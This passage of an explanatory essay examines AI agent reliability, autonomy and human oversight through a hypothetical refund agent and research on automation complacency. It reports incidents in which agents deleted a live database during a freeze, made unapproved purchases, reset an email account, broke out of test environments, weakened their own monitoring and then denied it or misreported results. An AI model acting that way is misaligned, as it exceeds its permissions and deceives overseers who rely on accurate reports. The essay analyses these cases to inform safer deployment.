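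The choice of threshold makes a large difference. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives its 50% horizon as about 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

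In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

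Both thresholds are far below what unattended refunds would need, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 200 of every 1,000 requests wrong. Marcus makes this objection to the 50% figure and adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

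They would start from a much lower level, though. On the kind of curve METR fits, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% implies roughly 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. The last two figures are extrapolations, and there is reason to distrust them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The smooth curve is therefore least accurate in the range where the 99% horizon would fall.

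Even the published time horizons are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single estimate, but a business deciding about one agent needs the estimate for that agent.

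A model with a 50% horizon can also be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. It was closer to agent A than to agent B. If a user could tell in advance which group a task belonged to, much of the unreliability would be manageable.

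METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam uses data of this sort to estimate the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. AI research is harder than refunds, so these numbers would not carry over to a shop, but they are a good reason to test an agent on the shop's own requests.

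### From "it is reliable" to "it may act alone"

Suppose the refund agent does well in such a test. The case for letting it act alone then has four premises, of which people usually state only the first:

1. The agent decides correctly in at least 99% of test cases.
2. Conditions at work will stay like those in the tests.
3. When the agent fails, somebody will notice in time to put it right.
4. The failures that nobody catches will cost no more than the shop can accept.

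Showing that an agent is reliable enough to act alone can take thousands of test requests. If an agent handles 300 representative requests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰). At 1,000 requests a week, a 1% error rate would mean about ten mistakes a week. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% by the same standard, the agent would need to handle about 3,000 requests without a mistake.

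Conditions often change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that companies migrate databases and change data formats, and they recommend retesting agents at regular intervals. In one of their examples, a date changes from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025, which anyone can still read correctly. The shop's courier made a worse change, because the same date could then be read as 4 March or 3 April, both plausible delivery dates.

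Letting a refund agent act alone can also change how customers behave, since they gain money when it makes a mistake. If they learn that nobody checks claims under $200, the shop can expect more claims for $190, and an error rate measured on last year's customers will no longer apply. The reliability study doesn't address this kind of behavior, because it covers natural variation and incidental faults and deliberately leaves out attacks.

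The premise that **failures are visible** is the weakest for this shop. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund will probably write again, but one who was wrongly paid has good reason not to, so complaints would reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments. The agent's own confidence might help, but only if it separates right decisions from wrong ones well, and the GAIA results give no reason to assume that it does. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than by algorithm, so some work passes automatic checks but still isn't good enough. People also tend to watch a system less closely the longer it goes without failing.

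The **bounded cost** premise requires a limit on losses, and an error rate gives only an average. Ten mistakes a week at $30 each cost $300. But the agent pays up to 960 refunds a week that fall below the $200 approval threshold, so in principle it could wrongly pay out almost $192,000. That would practically never happen if its mistakes were independent, but if they all came from one misread policy, the losses could far exceed $300 before anyone noticed. A weekly cap on refunds paid without approval would limit the losses whatever the agent's error rate. Benchmarks provide little evidence about this premise. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes METR's own admission that very few of its tasks punish mistakes.

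High reliability is thus necessary but not sufficient for unattended work. Only the first premise is about the agent. The others depend on the shop, its customers and its couriers, and the shop can make some of them true, such as by setting the cap. Rabanser and colleagues likewise warn that organisations could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

### Should the standard rise with autonomy?

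Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is merely annoying if a programmer reviews the code before using it, but when an agent's output is the final action, each failure has a direct effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

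A system has to be more reliable to act alone than to act under effective review. If a shop tolerates mistakes in 1% of its refunds, an AI agent that decides refunds alone has to be right 99% of the time. If a clerk reviews every decision and catches 80% of the mistakes, the agent only has to be right 95% of the time, because the clerk misses a fifth of its 5% error rate, which leaves 1%. But this lower standard depends on the clerk catching that many mistakes, and a clerk who approves everything unread catches none. A shop that relaxes its standard because a person is in the loop should find out how many errors that person catches.

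The reliability a system needs can't depend on its autonomy alone, since an unsupervised agent with only a calculator may do little damage. Other industries base the requirement on the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a model. They don't propose a number for agents, and a single number would make little sense for products as different as a refund agent and a coding assistant.

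### Will better models make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately as developers build more capable models. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty every time, but they call this point practically vacuous because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

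That reply slightly understates the objection. By the researchers' formula, an agent that is right 90% of the time must have a consistency of at least 0.64, which is agent B's score. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 0.96. Greater accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency well before an agent becomes perfect, so the two measures are less independent than the researchers suggest.

Their results nonetheless show that more capable models are not necessarily more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Part of the explanation may also be that a weak model that fails the same task five times out of five receives a perfect consistency score.

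In practice, people give better models harder work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A shop whose agent had mastered late parcels would probably move it on to disputed damage claims, where it would be less accurate and fail in less familiar ways. Even if the agent stayed with late parcels and reached 99% accuracy, the shop would have ten wrong decisions to find in each week's thousand, and it would still matter whether they were all in one currency or scattered throughout.

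## What makes autonomous action safe or unsafe

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause harm. Suppose the shop tells its refund agent to send the full details of an order to anyone who quotes the order number. The agent does so consistently on all 1,000 requests, so any stranger who finds a packing slip in a recycling bin can get the customer's home address. Researchers at Anthropic use the term "harmful compliance" for cases in which a model follows a user's harmful request, and they distinguish these from cases in which a model acts against its instructions. Greater reliability does not help with harmful compliance, since a more reliable agent carries out the bad instruction more often.

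An agent can also fail often without harming anyone. If the refund agent's parcel-tracking lookup times out on 300 requests a week and the agent passes them all to the clerk, the agent is unreliable, but no customer loses money or privacy. Safety depends on how much damage a system's actions cause, including when it works as designed.

An agent's reliability becomes a safety issue when its mistakes can do damage. A wrong date does no harm in a draft that nobody sends, but the same error in a payment run cost a shop $3,600.

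### What decides the harm

**Severity** is how bad the result of one wrong action is for those it affects. **Reversibility** is how much of that result people can undo, and how soon. The **reach** of an agent's permissions is everything its accounts and tools let it access or change, whether or not the task requires it. **Speed relative to human response** is how many actions an agent completes before a person can notice a problem and stop the agent.

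Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar list: what a system can do, which actions people permit, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They treat recovery as a separate question. Their subject is human extinction, but the list applies equally well to a shop.

People tend to underestimate an agent's reach because they think about the task they are handing over and forget what else the same access allows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent that had remote login access to its user's computer, made changes nobody had intended, and left the machine unusable.

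The refund agent's three tools differ a good deal on these variables. The figures are invented.

| Action | Severity of one mistake | Reversibility | Reach | Speed against the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an order | None by itself | Nothing to undo | Every order on file | Hundreds a minute, which she cannot follow |
| Paying a refund without approval | Up to $200 | Poor once the money has left | The shop's payment account | 20 a minute, while she needs two minutes to check one |
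| Emailing a customer | From a clumsy apology to a leaked address | None | Every customer's inbox | 20 a minute, while she needs one minute to read one |

Email can do more harm than payments, even though payments look like the most dangerous of the three, because each mistaken payment is limited to $200 and the harm from an email has no such limit. If the agent sends one customer's address to an abusive former partner, the shop cannot recall the message or sensibly estimate the damage in money. The agent could send that email because it can also read orders, which looks harmless in the table. An assessor who rates each tool separately will miss the harm that two of them can do together.

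When one fault repeats, the expected loss is roughly a product:

loss ≈ actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent × share of actions that are wrong × cost of each × share that nobody can undo

For the misread courier dates, this gives 20 × 30 × 0.2 × $30 × 1, or $3,600. Halving the clerk's response time would halve the loss, and so would recovering half the payments. Reach limits the total loss, as a weekly cap on refunds would. The formula works for losses that add up, like small refunds, but not for the leaked address.

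The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not detected. They paused access until they had built new tests and monitoring.

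### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that fully autonomous agents are too dangerous to build. They rank agents by how much control the model has over how a program runs. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks tools and their settings, and decides which steps to take and when to finish. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code.

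Only the top level counts as fully autonomous. The refund agent would sit one level below even if nobody watched it, because its three tools are fixed, so "fully autonomous" here does not mean "unsupervised".

The argument has four premises:

1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that is free to write and run its own code can override the limits people set.
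3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against those risks.
4. People who keep some control catch errors that the machine would not.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, over which people retain some control.

For premise 1, the paper collects statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorts them under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. In the paper's assessment, risk grows with autonomy for nine of these values, while benefits and risks grow together for the other five, including efficiency and equity. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a bank account could drain it.

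The best objection to the premise that more autonomy means more risk is that the danger comes from access. Suppose one refund agent pays customers without asking anyone, but only from a prepaid balance of $500 a week. Another asks a clerk to approve each refund but holds the password to the shop's main account. The first agent can lose $500 a week, while the second can empty the main account if it ever skips the approval step. More autonomy does increase risk when permissions stay the same, but real systems can't be ranked by autonomy alone, because limited permissions can make unsupervised action safe enough.

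Premise 2 is weaker if the limits are outside the agent's own code. A coding agent in a virtual machine with no network connection can write an email program but cannot send an email. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by defining full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". However, their table of levels omits those words and places any model that creates and runs new code at the top. Ordinary coding assistants are fully autonomous by the table's standard, though very few products meet the stricter definition.

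However, sealed environments can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face. A boundary outside the agent is better than one inside it, but somebody has to test whether it holds against the particular model.

**Premise 3** rests on a review of what people had written by early 2025, which can miss benefits that nobody had measured yet. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents now write a large and growing share of production code, so agents that write and run programs evidently benefit many programmers. That counts against the version of the argument in the table, but it is little evidence about agents without any constraints, which few programmers use. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the hope that a fully autonomous general intelligence might help with climate change or hunger, and reply that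 people should keep some control over such a system too.

The evidence for premise 4 is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

But people add errors of their own. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who panicked and took down an agent because he or she mistakenly thought it was stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. People also ignore correct alerts from machines. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

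The premise is sound when people have independent sources to compare and enough time to compare them, as they did in 1980. A clerk who approves refunds from the agent's own summary has neither. Human control can still be very effective when the right person uses it. Shapira and colleagues also describe an agent that agreed to leave a chat server after a researcher pressed it to. The agent had spent over an hour committing to leave when its owner reversed the decision with a single message.

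Given these objections, the paper's argument supports a narrower conclusion than its title. Developers have good reason not to build an agent that can both get past its own limits and reach systems where mistakes have severe consequences. The argument does little to settle whether they should build an agent with three tools and a spending cap.

### An instruction is not a limit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. According to SaaStr, eleven warnings in capital letters failed to stop the agent from changing code.

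The warnings were text that the agent could read and still fail to follow. The agent's permissions allowed the deletion because it worked directly on live data during development. Lemkin's company admits it had never imagined that the test and live versions shared one database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, but only because he did not rely on the agent's claim. When he asked what had happened, the agent produced an apology about having panicked, which is not evidence of what caused the deletion.

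Replit's fixes correspond quite closely to the variables. It separated development data from live data, which cut the agent's reach, and improved its system for restoring earlier versions. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, the only one of these changes that reduces autonomy. NDTV quotes chief executive Amjad Masad as saying the separation would prevent such accidents "categorically". Replit now tells customers that changes made during development do not directly modify live data. This is a strong protection against this accident, but not against an agent that has permission to publish.

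In a smaller incident in February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs that a shop could deliver. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

The harm was small, but the design fault matters for larger sums. The safeguard depended on Operator recognising that it had reached a purchase and stopping. With a payment card that required his approval for each transaction, Fowler would have had to approve the purchase whether or not Operator recognised it. In the same month, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously. Operator was consistent with that claim on paper, since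 its rules required approval for purchases.

OpenAI's account of October 20, 2026 describes agents that read instructions too broadly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, two agents on internal coding tasks considered whether to preserve the company's monitoring safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One wrongly denied having done so. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

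Weakening monitoring makes other mistakes more harmful because people take longer to notice them, even if it does no immediate damage. For example, a shop might rate "changing a notification setting" as trivial and reversible, even though that setting controls whether the clerk finds out about problems.

These are single incidents, and the Replit and Operator cases rest largely on one user's account, but there are others like them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue that scores cases by how far an agent exceeded its task and how it concealed this. It includes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and concealment.

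### When a task exceeds an agent's competence

A cautious agent would hand back a task that was beyond its abilities. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents the chance to do so. Each ran on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server, long-term memory and access to the command line. Command-line access let the agents install software and change their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail, and the study presents eleven cases of failure.

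Shapira and colleagues compare the agents against a six-level scale by Mirsky. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also recognise that a situation is beyond it and transfer control to a person. Shapira and colleagues consider the agents' understanding to be at level 2, but the agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing packages. The researchers say the agents lack a self-model.

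One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a made-up password secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. It proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Its owner had to set up the email again. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

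Ash asked for approval, but from someone with no authority to give it. It also never told its owner that its tools could not do the job.

Another researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly warned that resources would be wasted and that the programs would be hard to shut down later. But it did not act on this knowledge. It left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

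The agents were sometimes cautious. They often got stuck during setup and asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. One refused to forge an email's sender, no matter how harmless the researcher made it sound, and another refused to alter stored emails directly. But they mostly asked for help when they could not continue, and did so much less dependably when they were able to continue but should have stopped.

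This is a serious problem if the clerk waits for the agent to come to her. The refund agent will stop if a password is missing, but it may not stop when a customer writes that a broken glass jar cut her hand, because the message resembles an ordinary damage claim. The agent could pay $30 and send an apology that admits fault, even though a person, and possibly a lawyer, should have read the message first.

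The study also describes a real leak similar to that of the shop's address. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's email when asked for it directly. When asked to forward the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted one kind, severely overstated success, and found it in 1.8% of a public set of coding sessions. Shapira's study also had no comparison group of agents with less autonomy, so it cannot separate the effects of autonomy from those of broad access and immature software. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions.

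Some of the failures look easy to repair, such as the missing tool for deleting emails, but others may not be. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell who has the authority to command it. Training can help with related weaknesses. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training against this kept them within bounds for longer. Until an agent has shown that it hands over the right cases, the shop would do better to choose those cases itself, for instance by sending every message that mentions an injury to the clerk.

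### When autonomy makes things safer

Waiting for a person to act can cause harm, so keeping a person in charge is not always the cautious choice. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 21 metres before touching the brake. Automatic emergency braking starts sooner and does not depend on the driver looking at the road.

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states between cars with these systems and the same models without them. A warning alone, which leaves the braking to the driver, cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 27%. A warning combined with automatic braking cut it by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20%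 and 56%.

The gap does not measure the effect of autonomy alone, because drivers who pay extra for safety equipment may be more careful than others and the two kinds of system were not fitted to identical cars. But the gap is still large, and it is clear how autonomy contributes to it.

Emergency braking also does well on the factors that determine how much harm a system can cause. It acts far faster than a person, which would be alarming in a system with wide permissions, but it can only slow the car. Braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision, but this is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for a stationary lorry.

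Consistency is a less certain advantage for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues accept that hunger and lack of sleep don't affect how an agent treats customers, but point out that language models are inconsistent in other ways. Speed is the better reason to automate, particularly for protective actions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

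The refund shop could let a separate, simple program pause payments without asking anyone, for example once the agent has paid 20 late-delivery refunds on one courier's parcels in a morning, when the usual number is three. The misread dates produced four wrong refunds a minute, so the program would have paused payments after five minutes and limited the loss to $600, instead of the $3,600 lost by the time the clerk left her meeting. If the courier really had delivered late, the pause would have kept some customers waiting for their refunds until the clerk could check.

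## How supervising an autonomous system affects people

A program that pauses the shop's payments is only useful if the clerk can then work out whether the courier actually delivered late. To do that, she needs to know what a normal week of late deliveries looks like and what has been happening that morning. Before the shop had an agent, she would have learned both by doing the job.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. The paper defines an irony as a result directly opposite to what people might expect. Engineers automate a plant to depend less on its operators, but the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

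### The hardest work and the least practice

Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them from the system. Designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of operating problems. They also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, often an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. Mostly the operator has to monitor the system and take over when it isn't working.

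Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make very few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than normal.

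Taking over control also requires knowledge. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and this knowledge is harder to recall if they rarely use it. They also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

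Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that companies install computers because they make certain decisions better than people do, and then ask people to check those decisions.

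Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The shop could lose skills in the same way. A clerk who spent five years deciding refunds may quickly recognise an odd one. Her successor, who joins after the agent arrives and sees only the 40 largest refunds each week, has never decided an ordinary late-parcel claim.

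The paper is an argument built on earlier studies and industrial experience, and not all of it applies to office work. A clerk has no delicate controls and usually has more time. Bainbridge's difficult cases are systems that operators must keep stable because they cannot simply shut them down, such as an aircraft in flight, whereas a shop can stop paying refunds for an afternoon while its clerk catches up. The points about knowledge and attention apply much better to office work, because a pause gives the clerk time to investigate but not the experience to know what to look for.

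### Why people miss failures

Human factors researchers use three terms for what can go wrong. **Situation awareness** is understanding what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. At the shop, that would mean noticing that one courier's refunds have jumped, realising that the agent is misreading dates, and expecting the wrong payments to continue. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

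**Complacency** is checking too little because one assumes, without good reason, that the system is fine. **Automation bias** is the tendency to go along with a system even when it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing a bad refund because an AI agent raised no warning, and errors of commission, such as approving a bad refund because the agent recommended it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the two overlap, depend heavily on attention, and affect both experts and novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

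Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation on a personal computer while software monitored the instruments for malfunctions. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse than the other group at noticing malfunctions the software missed.

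Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) give more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* on what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, which involved 24 of the participants. The instruments malfunctioned 16 times in every ten minutes. At high reliability, the software caught 14 of these (87.5%) and left two to the person. At low reliability, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. Each malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds if nobody responded.

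After the first 40 minutes, people whose software varied were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate stayed low for people whose software was constant. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without warning. The constant group then improved but did not match the other group.

More surprisingly, the quality of the software made no significant difference within the constant group. People became complacent even about software that missed seven of 16 malfunctions. But the experiment had only 24 people spread over four arrangements, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

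Complacency seems to depend on how people divide their attention, so it is unfair to these participants that the word suggests laziness. The researchers had told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also to catch whatever the software missed. In the 1993 paper, people who had only the instruments to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. A clerk who only had to watch the refund agent might also do well, but the shop presumably bought the agent so that she could do other work.

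Failures were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in the shop. Even the better software missed one malfunction every five minutes. If the agent is right about 99% of the large refunds it sends for approval (an invented figure), a clerk who sees 40 a week will see a wrong one about once every two and a half weeks. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could persist with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but its experiments did not test this.

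Extra aids can create the same problem again. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people doing a simulated air traffic control task had two aids, a simple one that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing that the advanced aid had failed, which suggests that they had relied on the highlights to know where to look. If a shop highlights suspicious refunds, the highlighting should not use the same misread dates as the agent.

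### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments varied how reliable the automation was. The lumberjack effect instead concerns how much of the job the automation does. It is a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure, and the evidence for it is the pooled analysis of 18 studies that Wickens and colleagues defend.

The analysis ranked the designs in each study by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then scored how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). With more automation, routine performance tended to improve (an average of +0.51 across 16 studies), but performance after the automation failed tended to worsen (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), although two studies found the opposite. Because the scores compare only rankings, they show the direction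 of these effects but not their size.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with scores of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. The practical advice is to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. This is plausible because making a choice forces a person to think about the situation, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure.

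The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the idea on licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of software support. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

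Besides objecting that a valve in the plant had failed and not the support software, Wickens and colleagues raised four other points:

- The study measured situation awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.
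- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- In their own ratings, the crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

The point about awareness is persuasive. So is the point about sample size, because a study that small cannot show that an effect is absent. The lack of a measure of routine performance matters less, because if more automation made people handle failures worse, crews with more automation should have handled them worse regardless of their routine performance.

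The objection about the valve raises the harder question of what counts as a failure of automation. Software often works as its designers intended while something around it goes wrong. The refund agent, for example, misread the courier's dates because the courier had changed its data and the agent kept processing it as before. If researchers count only software breakdowns as failures, they may learn little about such cases from the lumberjack effect.

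Researchers still dispute whether the trade-off holds for professionals doing complex work, how large it is there, and which kinds of failure produce it. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued, in a reply to a defender of levels of automation, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave essentially unpredictably. If so, more laboratory studies of simple tasks will not settle the dispute. Wickens and colleagues also want more research with real operators, and accept that the effects could be as strong among them, weaker, or perhaps absent.

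Neither side studied a situation much like a clerk using an AI agent. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, points out that researchers found the classic effects in people trained to operate a system in a bounded domain, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI, most of them without such training. Pak leaves open whether the effects will persist, grow or change.

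### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the old problems are already returning. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the case against fully autonomous agents, and that case relied on people to catch machines' mistakes. With Passi, they now argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that people are losing the ability to catch those mistakes.

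They argue that someone who oversees an agent has to follow its plan, tools and results, and judge each step as an expert would. Agents produce all this faster than people can read it, so overseers take shortcuts, and repeated requests for approval wear down their attention. Overseers also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the skill to judge it. They add that developers may train later systems on approvals given with little thought.

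The evidence for these steps varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence on AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take shortcuts | Experienced developers trusted an agent's stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | People mistook fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy in chatbot answers |
| Repeated approval wears down attention | Mainly users' own accounts | Vigilance studies and research on alert fatigue among clinicians |
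| People lose skill and judgement | Developers became mentally distant from the code they had to review | Bainbridge's argument, and studies of students and essay writers who used AI |
| Careless approvals shape later systems | None; the paper presents this as a potential loop | People prefer flattering models to less flattering ones |

The most direct evidence is on shortcuts, and it comes from a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of developers who oversaw coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such shortcuts can be practical. A programmer who trusts code that passes its tests may be using limited time sensibly, as long as the tests are good. The Dhanorkar study therefore shows that people check agents' work incompletely, but not that they get worse at checking over time.

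Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that measured the same people before and after months of overseeing agents, which would be needed to show a decline in skill. They cite an anonymous complaint on Reddit and a blog post by the programmer Michael Taggart, who found that approving an agent's steps made the work "stultifying". These are believable accounts of boredom, but people can be bored without losing any skill. They also mention early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that those people would miss an agent's mistakes.

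Delegating work to an autonomous system is a likelier cause of skill loss than supervising the system. A clerk gets out of practice because the agent decides the refunds, and she would lose at least as much practice if she never looked at its decisions. Checking them carefully might even preserve some of her skill. The tedium of constant approval may explain lapses of attention better than it explains skill loss. Reducing the number of approvals could therefore relieve her boredom without giving her back any practice.

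The proposed training loop is the most speculative step. Suppose the shop's supplier treats every refund the clerk approves as an example of good work. When she is tired, she approves confident one-line summaries more readily than long, doubtful ones, so training would favour confident summaries, which are even easier to approve unread. The agent's approval rate would rise while her checking got worse. This requires the supplier to train on her approvals without checking them against actual outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues, who describe the loop, note that developers are moving from human feedback to AI feedback, which would weaken it.

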